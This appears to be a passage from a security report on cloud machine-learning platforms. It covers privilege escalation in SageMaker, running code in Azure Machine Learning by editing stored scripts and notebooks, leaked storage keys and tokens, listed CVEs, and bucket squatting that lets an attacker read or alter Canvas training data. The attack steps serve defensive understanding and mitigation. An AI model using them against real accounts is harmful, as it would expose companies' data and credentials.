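- **Container images.** The role could download images from any repository in the account. One contained a database username and password.

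SentinelOne sells tools for detecting such activity, and its test environment contained convenient targets. A company with no Cognito groups and no passwords in its images would be less exposed. But AWS's published policy lists the permissions, so the role almost certainly has them.

### Root access on notebook machines

Users of a SageMaker notebook instance have root access by default, which AWS says is useful for installing and testing software. Administrators can turn it off, but Security Risk Advisors' *Privilege Escalation in AWS and GCP Machine Learning Instances* (2024) found that a user could regain it.

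The cause was a mistake in the machine's file permissions, which let an ordinary user edit a script that the system later ran as root. The researcher had to wait up to a day for the system to run the altered script, which then gave him full control of the machine. He found a different mistake in Google's Vertex AI notebooks that had the same effect. Amazon and Google have fixed the problems.

Root access gives a user control of the notebook's machine, including other people's files on it and any monitoring software the company has installed. It does not in itself give the user a stronger AWS role, because an ordinary user can already act as the notebook's role from its command line.

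Turning off root access also doesn't stop the attack through start-up scripts. AWS runs these scripts as root whatever the setting, because they need root access to prepare the machine.

### Customers' permissions and AWS's defaults

The root access bug was the clearest fault on AWS's side, because the administrator had chosen the safer setting and it did not work. The old storage role also came from AWS. It let notebooks overwrite every file in the account, which customers who clicked through the quick setup had not chosen to allow. AWS changed both, though it maintained that SageMaker was working as expected in the case of the storage role.

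Grzelak's method is closer to exploiting a customer's mistake, because somebody has to give the analyst permission to manage other teams' notebooks, and AWS now warns about the consequences. Still, few administrators would guess that permission to restart and configure a machine also lets someone read everything the machine's role can read. Before AWS added its warnings, they would have had to work this out from how start-up scripts run.

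It is harder to say whether AWS or the customer is responsible for domain hopping. In its defence, AWS recommends the most restricted policy that will do the job and offers a separate setup for organisations. But its console automatically attaches the broad policy, which undoes the separation between the roles that the quick setup creates. Customers can reasonably be expected to replace a broad default before using it for payroll data, but it is less reasonable to expect them to know that giving two teams separate roles does not keep them apart.

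### Closing the routes, and the cost

The most effective control on new notebooks and jobs is to name the roles that each person or notebook may pass. A sample policy in AWS's *Permissions* lets a notebook's role start training, processing and tuning jobs and pass a designated job role to them. The administrator must also detach AmazonSageMakerFullAccess or explicitly deny its wider permission to pass roles, because AWS combines the permissions from all of a role's policies.

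This slows experiments. A data scientist who tries to use another role gets an error and, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting Amazon SageMaker AI Identity and Access*, has to ask an administrator for a policy change. The company also has to design several roles instead of one. AWS's *Permissions management* notes that many customers run all their jobs under a single execution role because it is an easy way to start.

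To protect existing notebooks, a company can restrict signed addresses to each notebook's owner, though this makes it harder for colleagues to share a notebook. It should also let only a few administrators change lifecycle configurations and update notebooks. Grzelak advises treating permission to change start-up code as permission to run any code under the machine's role. Data scientists would then have to ask an administrator for ordinary updates too, such as moving to a larger machine.

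Companies that can't accept that delay can watch for abuse instead. Grzelak suggests looking in AWS's activity logs for someone who stops, updates and restarts a notebook they don't normally manage. Elastic's rule *AWS SageMaker Notebook Lifecycle Configuration With Suspicious Script Content* decodes new start-up scripts and searches them for signs of an attack, such as code that collects credentials. Either alert may arrive after the script has run.

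Administrators can fix the storage problem by finding roles left over from the old quick setup and limiting each to the buckets it uses. This also limits the damage from a malicious model, provided that the company deploys the model under the narrower role. If the administrator forgets a bucket, training jobs that need it will fail with an "access denied" error. The cause can be tedious to find when the data belongs to another AWS account. In that case, AWS tells customers to check the role's policy, the bucket's policy and access to the encryption key.

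Turning off root access prevents users from installing some of the software they need. Administrators can install it for them through lifecycle configuration scripts, but that makes it more important to control who can edit those scripts.

AWS's SageMaker Role Manager helped administrators create narrower roles for particular kinds of user. By July 2026, AWS had closed it to new customers, according to AWS's *Role Manager availability change*. New customers now have to build these roles with AWS's general tools for managing permissions.

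## Running code in Azure Machine Learning by editing stored files

Grzelak used a highly privileged SageMaker role by changing the start-up script of a machine that already had it. Azure Machine Learning has a similar weakness, which an attacker may be able to exploit without any permissions on the machine learning service. Much of the code the platform runs is stored as ordinary files in the workspace's storage account. Anyone who can write to the account can edit those files, and the platform or another user may later run the edited version.

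The storage account holds code in two places. Blob containers, Azure's general-purpose file stores, contain the files for particular jobs. A file share, a drive that all the workspace's compute instances connect to, contains the notebooks and scripts people write. According to Microsoft, Jupyter, the usual notebook program, works from this drive by default. An edit made to the drive through the storage account therefore appears on all of those compute instances.

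Suppose the retailer's analyst uploads sales records to this account every week. Her administrator gave her write access to the whole account but no role in the workspace, thinking this would only let her handle files. That access may also let her run code as one of her colleagues.

### A replaced script in a scheduled pipeline

In 2025, Orca Security tested what someone in the analyst's position could do. A researcher created a workspace and a pipeline (a series of processing steps) built from components that Microsoft supplies for classifying text. The pipeline ran on a compute instance at scheduled times. The researcher then added a test user whose only permissions were to read and write files in the workspace's storage account.

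For each step of the pipeline, Azure had generated an invoker script, a short Python program that reads the step's settings and starts its main code. The test user could open these scripts, their configuration files and the logs of earlier runs. The folder names were the same in every workspace the researcher checked, so an attacker who had studied one workspace would know where to look in another.

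The test user replaced the script for a text-preparation step with one that fetched and printed a secret from the workspace's key vault, Azure's store for passwords and keys. The test user also edited the configuration file so that the step would run the new code. On the next scheduled run, Azure executed the script and saved its output in a log, where the test user could read the secret.

Because the log was in the same storage account, the script did not have to send anything over the internet. Blocking the machines' outgoing connections would therefore not have protected the secret.

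The researcher had put that secret in the vault for the test. Orca acknowledges that Microsoft doesn't expect customers to keep their own secrets in the workspace's vault, so a real attacker might find little there. But the test user could now run code on the compute instance, and the damage that code can do depends on which identities it can use.

### From one storage account to the whole subscription

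The researcher next created a second key vault outside the workspace and a user-assigned managed identity with administrator rights over that vault. With this identity attached to the compute instance, another altered script printed a secret from the second vault. This took some extra work because the pipeline's software did not properly pass the identity's credentials to Azure's usual login code.

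This access existed only because the researcher had granted it, but companies have good reasons to grant similar access. Microsoft describes a setup in which a compute cluster (a group of machines used for training) has a managed identity that can access protected data that the person running the job cannot. This setup is safe only while the company controls what code runs on the cluster.

Orca then repeated the test with a system-assigned identity and reported that the identity came with the Contributor role over the workspace's resource group. Orca seems to have confused two identities. Microsoft gives that role to the workspace's own identity and says that users cannot obtain its token. A compute instance has a separate identity, and Microsoft's *Create an Azure Machine Learning compute instance* tells customers to grant that identity access to stored data after creating the instance.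 So an intruder on the instance probably doesn't get the Contributor role automatically.

The final escalation did not depend on this. The script requested a token without specifying an identity and received one for the account that had created the compute instance. This was the researcher's main account, which held the Owner role on the subscription, the unit in which Azure groups and bills a customer's resources. Owners can grant roles to others, so the researcher used the token to make the test user an Owner too. The test user, who had started with access to one storage account, then controlled the whole subscription.

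Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* warned of "full subscription compromise under default configurations". The setting that provided the token was a default, but the script's access also depended on who had created the machine. If a data scientist with rights only in the workspace had created it, the script would have gained only those rights. Full compromise is more likely in a small company, where the person who set up the subscription may also train the models.

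### Why the code received its creator's token

Microsoft allows each compute instance only one owner and does not let other users share it as a development environment. The owner usually wants notebook code to open the files she can open, without her having to sign in each time. Single sign-on makes this possible by letting the instance obtain tokens in her name.

In *You Can't See Me*, Surana and Fiser found that a background program on the compute instance handles requests for tokens. It uses a certificate to prove to a Microsoft service which machine it is on, then passes the token back. The owner doesn't have to approve the request or be present. In Orca's experiment, the request came from a scheduled job.

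Attaching a managed identity with very few rights does not limit all code on the machine to those rights, though an administrator might assume it does. Microsoft's guide shows developers how to request a token for the managed identity, but an attacker's code can still obtain the owner's token.

Microsoft does guard against a closely related risk. When an administrator creates a compute instance for a data scientist and includes a set-up script, Azure turns single sign-on off, and only the data scientist can turn it on. Microsoft says it bars the administrator from doing so "due to security reasons", presumably because the script could otherwise act as the data scientist. Someone who can edit files on the shared drive poses much the same danger, but single sign-on is normally on from the start when people create an instance for themselves.

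### Hidden cells in a colleague's notebook

*Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)*, by the penetration testing company NetSPI, described an attack on notebooks in the file share. The attack required only permission to read and write the files.

NetSPI opened a notebook through the storage account and added a cell (a block of code) with a harmless command that displayed the current user's name. It also set the cell to hide its code and output on the notebook page. When the researchers ran the whole notebook in the browser, the only visible trace was an empty-looking cell with a green check mark, which someone rerunning a long notebook could easily miss.

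Unlike the invoker script, an altered notebook may sit unused for weeks. The attacker has to wait for somebody to run the notebook, or persuade somebody to, unless it belongs to a pipeline or runs on a schedule. The attacker also can't see the result immediately, so the hidden cell must either save its output in the notebook for the attacker to collect later or send it elsewhere.

When the owner runs the notebook, single sign-on again makes the attack more serious. NetSPI found that the new cell could obtain a token for the person running it. If the head of data was allowed to open the payroll and the retailer's analyst added such a cell to his notebook, the cell could copy the payroll for her the next time he ran it.

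If single sign-on is off and the user hasn't already signed in on the machine, the cell may instead produce a sign-in prompt, which could make the user suspicious. Turning off single sign-on does not protect the managed identity, because code on the machine can still find that identity's identifier and request its token.

According to NetSPI, Microsoft acknowledges that people who share a workspace can change one another's code, but had been less clear that someone with access only to the storage account could do so. Even if an administrator keeps outsiders away from the storage account, one data scientist can still alter another's notebook, so people with very different rights elsewhere in the company should probably not share a workspace.

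### Is storage access the same as compute access?

Microsoft told Orca that it is, and had taken a similar position on Azure Functions, a service for running small programs. Microsoft's *Best practices regarding Azure Storage Keys, Azure Functions, and Azure Role Based Access* (2023) said that its investigators had judged an earlier report from Orca "not a security issue", but it also announced changes to how the Functions tools work with storage accounts.

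There are good arguments for Microsoft's view. The code has to be stored somewhere, and whoever can change it will always have some control over what the machines do. Orca's test user also started with write access that an administrator had deliberately granted.

Orca's objection depends on what its code reached outside the workspace. The second key vault is a fairly weak example because the vault's owner had given the compute instance an identity that could open it. Anyone entitled to run code on that instance could have used the identity in the same way.

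If access to storage counts as access to compute, as Microsoft holds, then anyone who can write to the storage account can potentially act as any person with a compute instance in the workspace. Yet Microsoft treats each instance as personal, and doesn't let even an administrator who created one for somebody else turn on single sign-on. An administrator who accepted Microsoft's rule would expect a storage user to be able to run code with the workspace's permissions, but would be much less likely to expect that user to be able to use a colleague's Owner role over the entire subscription.

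### What Microsoft changed

Microsoft called the behaviour intended but still changed how jobs find their code. Jobs now run from a snapshot, a saved copy of the component's code, instead of reading the script from the storage account when they start. Orca Security reports that editing the stored script no longer affects existing or scheduled jobs. The new code takes effect only if someone updates the component or registers it again. Orca considers the vulnerability it reported essentially fixed.

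Microsoft also revised its documentation and, by January 2026, was telling administrators not to give storage account access to anyone who should not have access to the workspace's machines or identities, because they could change code that runs in the workspace and so reach its data and credentials. An administrator who read this would understand the analyst's position much better, though Microsoft does not mention that the credentials may include a colleague's own sign-in.

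Microsoft also promised Orca that a future version of the Azure Machine Learning API would have single sign-on off by default. As of March 2026, it had apparently not done so, at least for customers who create compute instances with its Python library. *ComputeInstance Class*, the library's reference entry for these machines, still listed the default as "True" in December 2025. The release history in *azure-ai-ml 1.32.0* (2026) runs to March and lists no change to that default.

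The API's own default is less clear. Microsoft's reference for deployment templates covers versions up to a preview from July 2025 and includes the single sign-on setting, but does not give its default. Microsoft could have changed the API's default in one of these versions, or in a later one, without changing the Python library. Customers would then need to check what their own tools request.

A safer default would also take time to spread. Deployment templates specify the API version they use, so a company with an old template could keep creating machines with the old default. The new default might not change existing machines either.

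### What the snapshot leaves open

The snapshot blocks the attack Orca demonstrated, in which someone changes a script between two runs of a scheduled job. It doesn't help if the code was altered before the platform copied it. An attacker could edit a script on the shared drive and wait for a data scientist to build a component from it. The snapshot would then contain the attacker's version, and every job using the component would run it.

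It is also unclear how well Azure protects the copies. In May 2023, long before Orca's report, Microsoft began putting each new code snapshot in its own storage container so that customers could control access more precisely. Surana listed snapshots among the contents of the workspace's storage account that year. If scheduled jobs now use copies in the same account, a user with write access to the whole account might try to edit those instead. Orca did not report testing this, and Microsoft may keep the new copies elsewhere or check them for changes.

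Notebooks remain exposed when people run them by hand, because the owner opens the current file from the shared drive, including any cell someone else has added. Snapshots of pipeline components don't prevent this. Python files that a notebook loads from the drive are also exposed, and malicious code could be harder to notice there because the notebook itself would look unchanged.

It is harder to tell whether scheduled notebooks can still be attacked this way. If a notebook runs as part of a job that has its own snapshot, editing the original should no longer change what runs, but NetSPI did not report testing notebooks under the new arrangement.

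Microsoft advises customers to run only notebooks and scripts from trusted sources, such as those their security team has reviewed. This advice is sensible for a notebook downloaded from the internet, but it offers little protection to a data scientist who opens her own notebook and has no reason to think anyone else has edited it.

### Controlling who can write to the storage account

The most useful control is to give fewer people write access to the workspace's storage account. The retailer's analyst needs to deliver sales records, but the records don't have to go into the account that holds the company's notebooks. The retailer could put them in a separate storage account and connect it to the workspace as a data source. The analyst could then do her job without being able to change any code.

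Data scientists need to save their notebooks, so the company can't make the file share read-only for everyone. It could instead give groups with different levels of access separate workspaces, each with its own storage account. The company would then have more workspaces to maintain, and the groups would find it harder to work together.

Anyone with the account key can open the files without an assigned role, so changing people's roles is not enough to protect them. An attacker might find the key in a leaked file or log. Microsoft's February 2026 guide said that the storage account must allow key access before anyone can create a compute instance, so customers who use compute instances can't solve this by disabling keys.

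Orca also recommends locking important scripts against changes, keeping earlier versions and comparing each script with a known good copy before running it. These measures suit pipeline code that a team has finished and approved, but they would be tiresome for notebooks that people edit all day. Even there, saved versions would help a company find out what an intruder had changed.

### Limiting what the code can do

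Customers can turn off single sign-on when they create a compute instance, so that an intruder's code can't use it to obtain the owner's token. Microsoft's *az ml compute* also describes a command for turning it off on an existing instance, which it still labeled a preview in March 2026.

Some owners will find it inconvenient to work without single sign-on and turn it back on. Since July 2024, users with Microsoft's separate permission for enabling single sign-on have not needed the broader right to change the machine. A company that wants the setting to stay off should check which of its roles include this permission. Without single sign-on, users may also sign in to Azure manually on the compute instance, and code that runs later could probably use that session.

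With single sign-on off, the managed identity largely determines what malicious code can reach, so it should have access only to the data and services that the machine needs. This can conflict with idle shutdown, which saves money by turning off compute instances that nobody is using. If an instance has a managed identity, idle shutdown works only if that identity has Contributor access to the workspace, which gives any code on the machine wide control over the workspace. A fixed daily shutdown time may avoid the need for that access, but it could interrupt someone who is working late.

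Companies can also watch for edits. NetSPI suggests checking Azure's activity log for anyone listing the storage account's keys, and monitoring the file share for unusual changes to notebooks. The first check would miss an attacker who already has a key or whose own role lets them change the files. The second requires the company to turn on detailed storage logging, and someone would still have to distinguish a malicious edit from the many that data scientists make every day.

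## Leaked storage keys and other stored credentials

The attacks on Azure notebooks and pipeline scripts begin with write access to the workspace's storage account. An attacker can get that access from an account key, a long random password that lets anyone who holds it read, change and delete everything in the account. Each storage account has two of these keys.

The key also doesn't identify who is using it. Surana writes in *Uncovering Silent Threats in Azure Machine Learning Service* that a program opening the workspace's file share gives the storage account's name as its user name and the key as its password. If data scientists and an intruder use the same key, Azure cannot tell them apart by their credentials. Surana and Fiser add that, by default, anyone with the key can reach a new workspace's storage account from the public internet. An intruder who copies the key can therefore use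 it from their own computer.

### Keys, signed links and roles

An employee who wants to share a single file can instead create a signed link, which Azure calls a shared access signature or SAS token. The creator chooses which files the link opens, what its holder may do with them and when it expires. An administrator can also assign a role to a named person or program.

| | Account key | Signed link | Assigned role |
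|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Everything in the account | Anything from one file to the whole account | Whatever the administrator chooses |
| Lifetime | Until someone replaces the key | Until its expiry date, which can be decades away | Until an administrator removes the role |
| Identifies its user | No | Usually not | Yes |
| How to cancel it | Replace the key, which also cancels every link signed with it | Usually by replacing the key that signed it | Remove the role from that person or program |

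Administrators have trouble keeping track of signed links. When an employee creates the most popular kind, an account SAS, the browser downloads the account key and signs the link on the employee's computer. Azure does not record this, as the cloud security company Wiz explained in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*. Administrators therefore can't list existing links, and the storage account still looks private. An intruder who briefly holds the key can create a link that lasts for years and keep it as a back door.

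The Microsoft Security Response Center's *Microsoft mitigated exposure of internal information in a storage account* (2023) points out that customers can cancel a link at any time by replacing the key, or cancel links to a single container without replacing it. Wiz objects that nobody can cancel an individual account SAS. Both are right, because Microsoft's second method works only for links that their creator has tied to a stored access policy, a set of rules that Azure stores.

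Wiz recommends a user delegation SAS for short-term sharing. An employee signs it with their own identity, and it lasts at most seven days. Microsoft advises that any link last an hour or less.

### What a Reader could fetch

Azure Machine Learning saves credentials so that data scientists don't have to write them into their code. Each workspace has datastores, which are saved connections to the company's data. NetSPI found that these connections can contain account keys, signed links, database passwords and the secrets of service principals, which are Azure accounts for programs.

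Suppose the retailer gives an outside auditor the Reader role on its workspace so that she can see which models and connections exist. Aled Mehta and Christian Philipov showed in a talk at the Disobey security conference that a Reader could also obtain the storage keys and service principal secrets behind those connections. A Reader only had to request each connection's details from the platform's web interface and ask for the secret to be included. The auditor could then have opened the retailer's data without any role on the storage account.

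Microsoft had fixed this by the time NetSPI looked into it, but NetSPI found that a Reader could still get a key from another address in the same interface, the one that returns the workspace's default connection. That key opened the storage account containing the notebooks, so the auditor could have altered a colleague's notebook. Microsoft promptly corrected the permissions after NetSPI reported the problem.

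These two exposures are among the clearest faults on Microsoft's side. An administrator who assigns a role called Reader means to let someone view a workspace, and has no reason to think this includes passwords for the databases connected to it.

After the fixes, anyone with write permission on the workspace could still fetch all these credentials, and NetSPI published a tool that collects them. A data scientist who copies a key can keep using it after she leaves the company and an administrator removes her roles, until someone replaces the key. While she still works there, having the key may not seem like much of an escalation, since her notebooks can already use the same connections.

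An intruder can also combine this with the attack on notebooks. NetSPI describes using a token stolen through an altered notebook to collect every credential saved in the workspace. Some of these credentials may open databases unrelated to the storage account where the attack began. Companies can watch Azure's activity log for requests to list a workspace's secrets, although legitimate tools may make the same requests.

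### Keys and tokens in log files

Surana, of the security company Trend Micro, began a series on Azure Machine Learning in 2023. The first part covered credentials left on compute instances.

The command that connected an instance to the workspace's file share at start-up contained the account key, and the machine wrote that command to two logs, one for start-up error messages and the other for commands run with administrator rights.

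Microsoft began masking the key in the logs. While checking how the fix worked, Surana found the key again in the settings files of two agents, which are small programs that Microsoft installs on each instance to manage it.

A token for the instance's owner appeared in a fourth place, the log of the instance's web server. When the owner closed a terminal in the browser, the browser sent the token as part of a web address, and the server logged the address. These tokens lasted about 90 minutes on average. Anyone who copied one before it expired could use it outside Azure with whatever roles the owner had.

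Reading some of these files required administrator rights, but the default user on a compute instance can obtain those rights. A colleague who slipped code into the owner's notebook could therefore have read the files. Surana also found a public GitHub discussion about Azure Batch AI, an earlier Microsoft service, in which someone asked for the logs from the same start-up folder. A customer who posted those logs could have unintentionally published a storage key.

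Trend Micro reported the first of these leaks in August 2022, according to *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Service Cleartext Storage of Credentials Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023) from its Zero Day Initiative, a programme for reporting flaws to the companies that can fix them. The Zero Day Initiative says Microsoft removed the key from the log of administrator commands on October 31, 2022, and from the agents' settings files on December 7.

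In February 2023, Microsoft published the problem under the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2023-23382. Surana checked again after the fixes and found that the instance no longer stored the key in any file or received the owner's token.

### Reading a compute instance's logs from a neighbouring machine

One of the two agents had another flaw, which Surana named MLSee. The agent, whose main job is to keep the file share connected, accepted requests from other machines on the same private network without checking who sent them.

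Surana tested this from an ordinary virtual machine next to a compute instance. The agent returned a list of the services running on the instance and, on request, their logs. The Jupyter log was the most useful because it included commands that the user had run with administrator rights from a browser terminal. An intruder on the neighbouring machine could have read any database password typed as part of such a command.

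The attacker first needed a machine on the private network, which ruled out most outsiders. But Microsoft recommends putting Azure Machine Learning on a private network, so a customer who followed that advice could still be attacked from any compromised machine there. According to Surana, the attack also left no trace in Azure's own logs.

Microsoft published the flaw in April 2023 as CVE-2023-28312, with a severity score of 6.5 out of 10. This time customers had to act, and GCVE's *Azure Machine Learning Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2023), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, explains how to check the software version on each compute instance and gives 3.0.02199.0001 as the first safe one. On a fixed instance, other machines can no longer reach the agent directly.

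### Staying in a workspace after a key change

If an intruder copies the retailer's account key, replacing the key will not necessarily keep the intruder out, as Surana and Fiser found in 2023.

The researchers copied the certificate that identifies a compute instance, and its private key, to a computer outside the instance. They first used both to request a token for one of the instance's identities, but the service that issues these tokens rejected the request.

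The agent that connects the file share uses a second Microsoft service, which accepted the same certificate. This service returned the storage account's key encrypted, but the agent's settings on the instance contained everything needed to decrypt it, and an intruder could have copied those settings too. When the researchers replaced the account key and repeated the request, the service returned the new key.

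The second service also issued tokens for the instance's managed identity. According to Microsoft's documentation, managed identities can be used only from the resource they belong to, so this violated a basic guarantee of the design.

The retailer would have had trouble noticing the stolen certificate being used, because Azure's sign-in logs for such a request looked almost like those for a normal one and contained no network address to show where it came from. The certificate was valid for two years, and the researchers found no way to cancel it except by deleting the compute instance.

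Microsoft rated the flaw as low severity. That is partly defensible, because an attacker first had to run code with high privileges on the instance, according to Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Compute Instance certificate Exposure of Resource* (2023), and could already do a great deal of damage with that access. But the rating gives little weight to what happens afterwards. A company that had found the break-in, cleaned up the notebooks and changed its keys would have wrongly believed that the attack was over.

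Trend Micro reported the flaw on April 7, 2023. In July, Microsoft promised a fix within 30 to 45 days, but there was still no fix when the Zero Day Initiative published its advisory on August 9. Surana left the details out of that month's Black Hat talk at Microsoft's request. Microsoft later confirmed that it had fixed the flaw as of January 2024, so the certificate no longer works outside the compute instance. Code running on the instance can presumably still obtain the current key, because the agent needs it to connect the file share.

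### The link that exposed 38 terabytes

Microsoft's AI researchers exposed far more data by sharing a link than any of these flaws is known to have exposed. They published the link on GitHub in July 2020 so that others could download their image-recognition models. In June 2023, Wiz found that the link gave access to the entire storage account, including about 38 terabytes of private files.

Among them were backups of two employees' computers. These contained passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 Microsoft employees.

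The link also gave full control, so anyone who had it could change or delete files. The researchers had published their models in a pickle-based format, so an attacker could have hidden code in a model that other researchers would load from a source they trusted. Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported that anyone had done so.

The original link expired on October 5, 2021. The next day, someone extended it to October 2051. Microsoft cancelled it on June 24, 2023, two days after Wiz reported it, when it had been on GitHub for almost three years. Wiz made the incident public that September.

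Microsoft said that the exposed information concerned two former employees and their workstations, and that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It also said that its scanner for Microsoft's public code had detected the link but wrongly recorded it as a false alarm. Microsoft fixed the cause and expanded the check that GitHub runs on public code, which now looks for any Azure link that grants excessive permissions or stays valid too long.

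Microsoft maintained that there was no vulnerability in Azure Storage or in signed links. That is fair, because the link worked as its creator had set it up. But Azure let an employee create a link that granted full control for 30 years, and it gave administrators no list of links where they might have noticed it. The Reader role problem was different, because Azure itself gave credentials to people who should not have had them.

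The storage account probably belonged to an Azure Machine Learning workspace. Surana and Fiser concluded this from its name, which followed Azure's pattern for new workspaces, and from containers whose names began with "azureml". Wiz recommends a separate storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. A workspace's account is a particularly poor place for public files because it also holds notebooks, logs and training data.

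### Later vulnerabilities with few public details

Microsoft published six more Azure Machine Learning vulnerabilities between April 2025 and May 2026, which stack.watch's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning* lists with their scores.

| CVE number | Published | Severity | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-30390 | April 30, 2025 | 9.9 | Improper authorisation |
| CVE-2025-49746 | July 18, 2025 | 9.9 | Improper authorisation |
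| CVE-2025-49747 | July 18, 2025 | 9.9 | Missing authorisation |
| CVE-2025-47995 | July 18, 2025 | 6.5 | Weak authentication |
| CVE-2026-32207 | May 7, 2026 | 8.8 | Cross-site scripting |
| CVE-2026-33833 | May 12, 2026 | 8.2 | Injection |

Three of these vulnerabilities have far higher severity scores than any in Trend Micro's series, but outsiders know much less about them. MITRE's *Azure ML Compute Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), the official record of the first, attributes it in a single sentence to improper authorisation, which could let an attacker who already had some rights gain more over a network.

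The score's breakdown shows that the attacker needed only low-level rights and no help from another user, and that the damage could spread beyond the component that contained the flaw. A customer can tell from this that the problem was serious, but not which permission an attacker needed, whether one customer could have reached another's workspace, or how long the flaw had existed.

A Microsoft employee found CVE-2025-49747. According to Microsoft's advisory, copied in GCVE's *Azure Machine Learning Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2025), Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, customers did not need to do anything, and nobody was known to have exploited it.

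The two flaws from May 2026 affected notebooks. Cross-site scripting runs an attacker's script in someone else's browser, on a page that person trusts. On a notebook page, such a script might be able to act as the signed-in user, but the published descriptions don't explain whether these flaws allowed that. STAR Labs' *Azure Machine Learning Notebook Spoofing Vulnerability* (2026) indicates that an attacker needed no privileges to exploit CVE-2026-33833, but that a user had to do something first, such as opening a link.

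Microsoft fixed another Azure Machine Learning flaw in September 2026, one that could disclose information. It was one of 18 cloud vulnerabilities Microsoft published on the same day, according to 三村's *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正 7件がCVSS 10.0、顧客側の更新作業は不要(CVE-2026-85889)他* (2026). The batch also included a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10 in Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's related platform for building AI applications and agents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) reported that an important function had not required users to authenticate. Microsoft had found no sign that attackers had used either flaw.

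Zero Day Initiative's *Microsoft Azure Machine Learning Environments Denial-of-Service Vulnerability* (2025) traced a minor flaw, with a CVSS score of 3.7, to predictable names for Azure's container registries. An outsider could use these names to disrupt a workspace.

The missing details matter because a fix does not cancel credentials that someone has already stolen. In November 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw that attackers had exploited in Azure API Management, a separate service. CESNET warned in *Microsoft fixes an actively exploited vulnerability in Azure API Management* that affected customers still had to replace the passwords and keys stored there. An Azure Machine Learning customer who reads only that an authorisation flaw existed can't easily judge whether to do the same.

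### Where identities can replace keys

Companies can avoid many of these leaks by setting up datastores without saved credentials. Azure then checks the user's or job's identity each time that user or job opens the data. A Reader would have no key to fetch, and an administrator could remove one person's access without interrupting everyone else's.

If the company also turns off key access to the storage account, links signed with the key stop working. This would have disabled the link that Microsoft's researchers published. Employees could still share files through links signed with their own identities, but they would have to renew those links at least once a week.

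Key access is difficult to disable on the workspace's own storage account. In 2023, Surana found that datastores could connect to Azure file shares only with stored credentials. In February 2026, customers who wanted compute instances still had to allow key access.

The retailer could therefore keep its payroll and sales records in a second storage account with key access turned off, and allow keys only on the workspace's account. A leaked key would then not give direct access to the payroll records, but it would still give access to the notebooks, and an attacker might be able to reach the payroll records through them.

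NetSPI's list of saved credentials includes user names and passwords for SQL, PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. If the company can't replace these, it can at least give the workspace a database user that can read only the tables its models need.

Managed identities also depend on secrets, but Microsoft, not the customer, manages them. The certificate on each compute instance was one such secret. *Breaking Managed Identity Barriers in Azure Services*, by Fiser and Surana, describes a similar problem in Azure Functions. They could use information from inside a running program to obtain valid tokens outside Azure. They found the problem in April 2022, and Microsoft was still working on a fix in September 2023.

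When a secret of this kind leaks, the customer may have to wait for Microsoft to replace it. But the tokens obtained with it expire quickly, and the customer decides what the identity can access. A company can restrict a managed identity to a single container of sales records, whereas an account key always gives access to the whole storage account.

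## Predictable storage bucket names in SageMaker and Vertex AI

In bucket squatting, an attacker registers a bucket name that the victim's software will later use. The software then puts the victim's files in the attacker's bucket, so the attacker doesn't need a stolen account key to get them.

Researchers reported this weakness in SageMaker in 2024 and found it in two features of Vertex AI by March 2026. Amazon and Google have fixed all three cases. The attacker needed no account at the victim's company and no permissions on its platform, unlike the auditor who could fetch passwords with Azure's Reader role.

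### How a stranger can claim a company's bucket name

Bucket names on Amazon S3 and Google Cloud Storage are normally unique across all customers. If one company has a bucket called "sales-records", nobody else can create one with that name.

Software that creates buckets automatically therefore needs a different name for each customer. An easy solution is to combine a fixed word with the customer's account number and the region, which is the group of data centres where the bucket will be. The software can then work out the same name whenever it runs, but anyone else who knows the account number can work it out too.

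The software then checks whether the bucket exists and creates it if it doesn't. If the bucket already exists, the software treats it as one it created on an earlier run and uses it without checking who owns it. An attacker who registered the name first therefore receives the files.

A storage service normally blocks a company from writing to a bucket it doesn't own, but the attacker, who owns this bucket, can change its settings to allow the company's writes. The company's software then finds a bucket with the right name that accepts its files, and no error appears.

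A company that already has its bucket in a region is safe there, because nobody else can take the name. Suppose the retailer has trained models in Virginia for years and then trains one in Frankfurt for the first time. Its software looks for a different bucket, with Frankfurt's region code in the name, which an attacker could already have registered.

Ian Mckay's *S3 Bucket Namesquatting* (2019), on the blog One Cloud Please, described this problem on AWS. Mckay had noticed that AWS teams and other companies often kept one bucket per region and put the region's name in the bucket's name. AWS doesn't usually publicise the names of new regions in advance, but they appear early in public logs of web certificates, and some are easy to guess. Mckay registered many of the matching bucket names before the regions opened, including one that CloudFormation needed in Osaka. By July 2019 Mckay had arranged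 to hand AWS the last 52 buckets that its services needed.

Other companies had made the same mistake. Sumo Logic, which analyses log files, gave customers a template that fetched a small program from a bucket in their region and ran it in their AWS account. Mckay registered the bucket for the Stockholm region before the region opened. An attacker who registered it first could have supplied a malicious program for the template to run. Sumo Logic changed its template to look up each bucket in a list instead of working out the name from the region.

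### Training data in SageMaker Canvas

Aqua Security's *Bucket Monopoly* reported bucket names that attackers could exploit in six AWS services, including SageMaker. In SageMaker, the weakness was in Canvas, a tool for building models without writing code. When someone set up Canvas, SageMaker created a bucket whose name consisted of the word "sagemaker", the region and the customer's account number.

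To prepare, an attacker needed the retailer's account number and a region where the retailer did not yet have this bucket. The attacker could then create the bucket in their own account and give the retailer permission to use it.

Account numbers are easy to find because companies include them in published code and documentation. Aqua's search for them on GitHub returned about 157,000 results. An attacker can also work out the account number from an AWS access key's identifier, which is less sensitive than the key itself.

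AWS says account numbers are not secret, but Aqua advises customers to treat them as secrets. A company loses little by removing its number from public code, but it can't delete copies that other people already have. Software is safer if it doesn't depend on the number being secret.

Canvas saved data in the bucket whenever a user created a dataset or imported records, and later read the data back to build a model. An attacker who owned the bucket could read the training data and change it before Canvas used it. For example, the retailer's analyst might import a list showing which shoppers have stopped buying. The attacker could copy the list, then swap the labels for loyal and lost shoppers. The model would train without any error, and the retailer might send its discounts to the wrong people.

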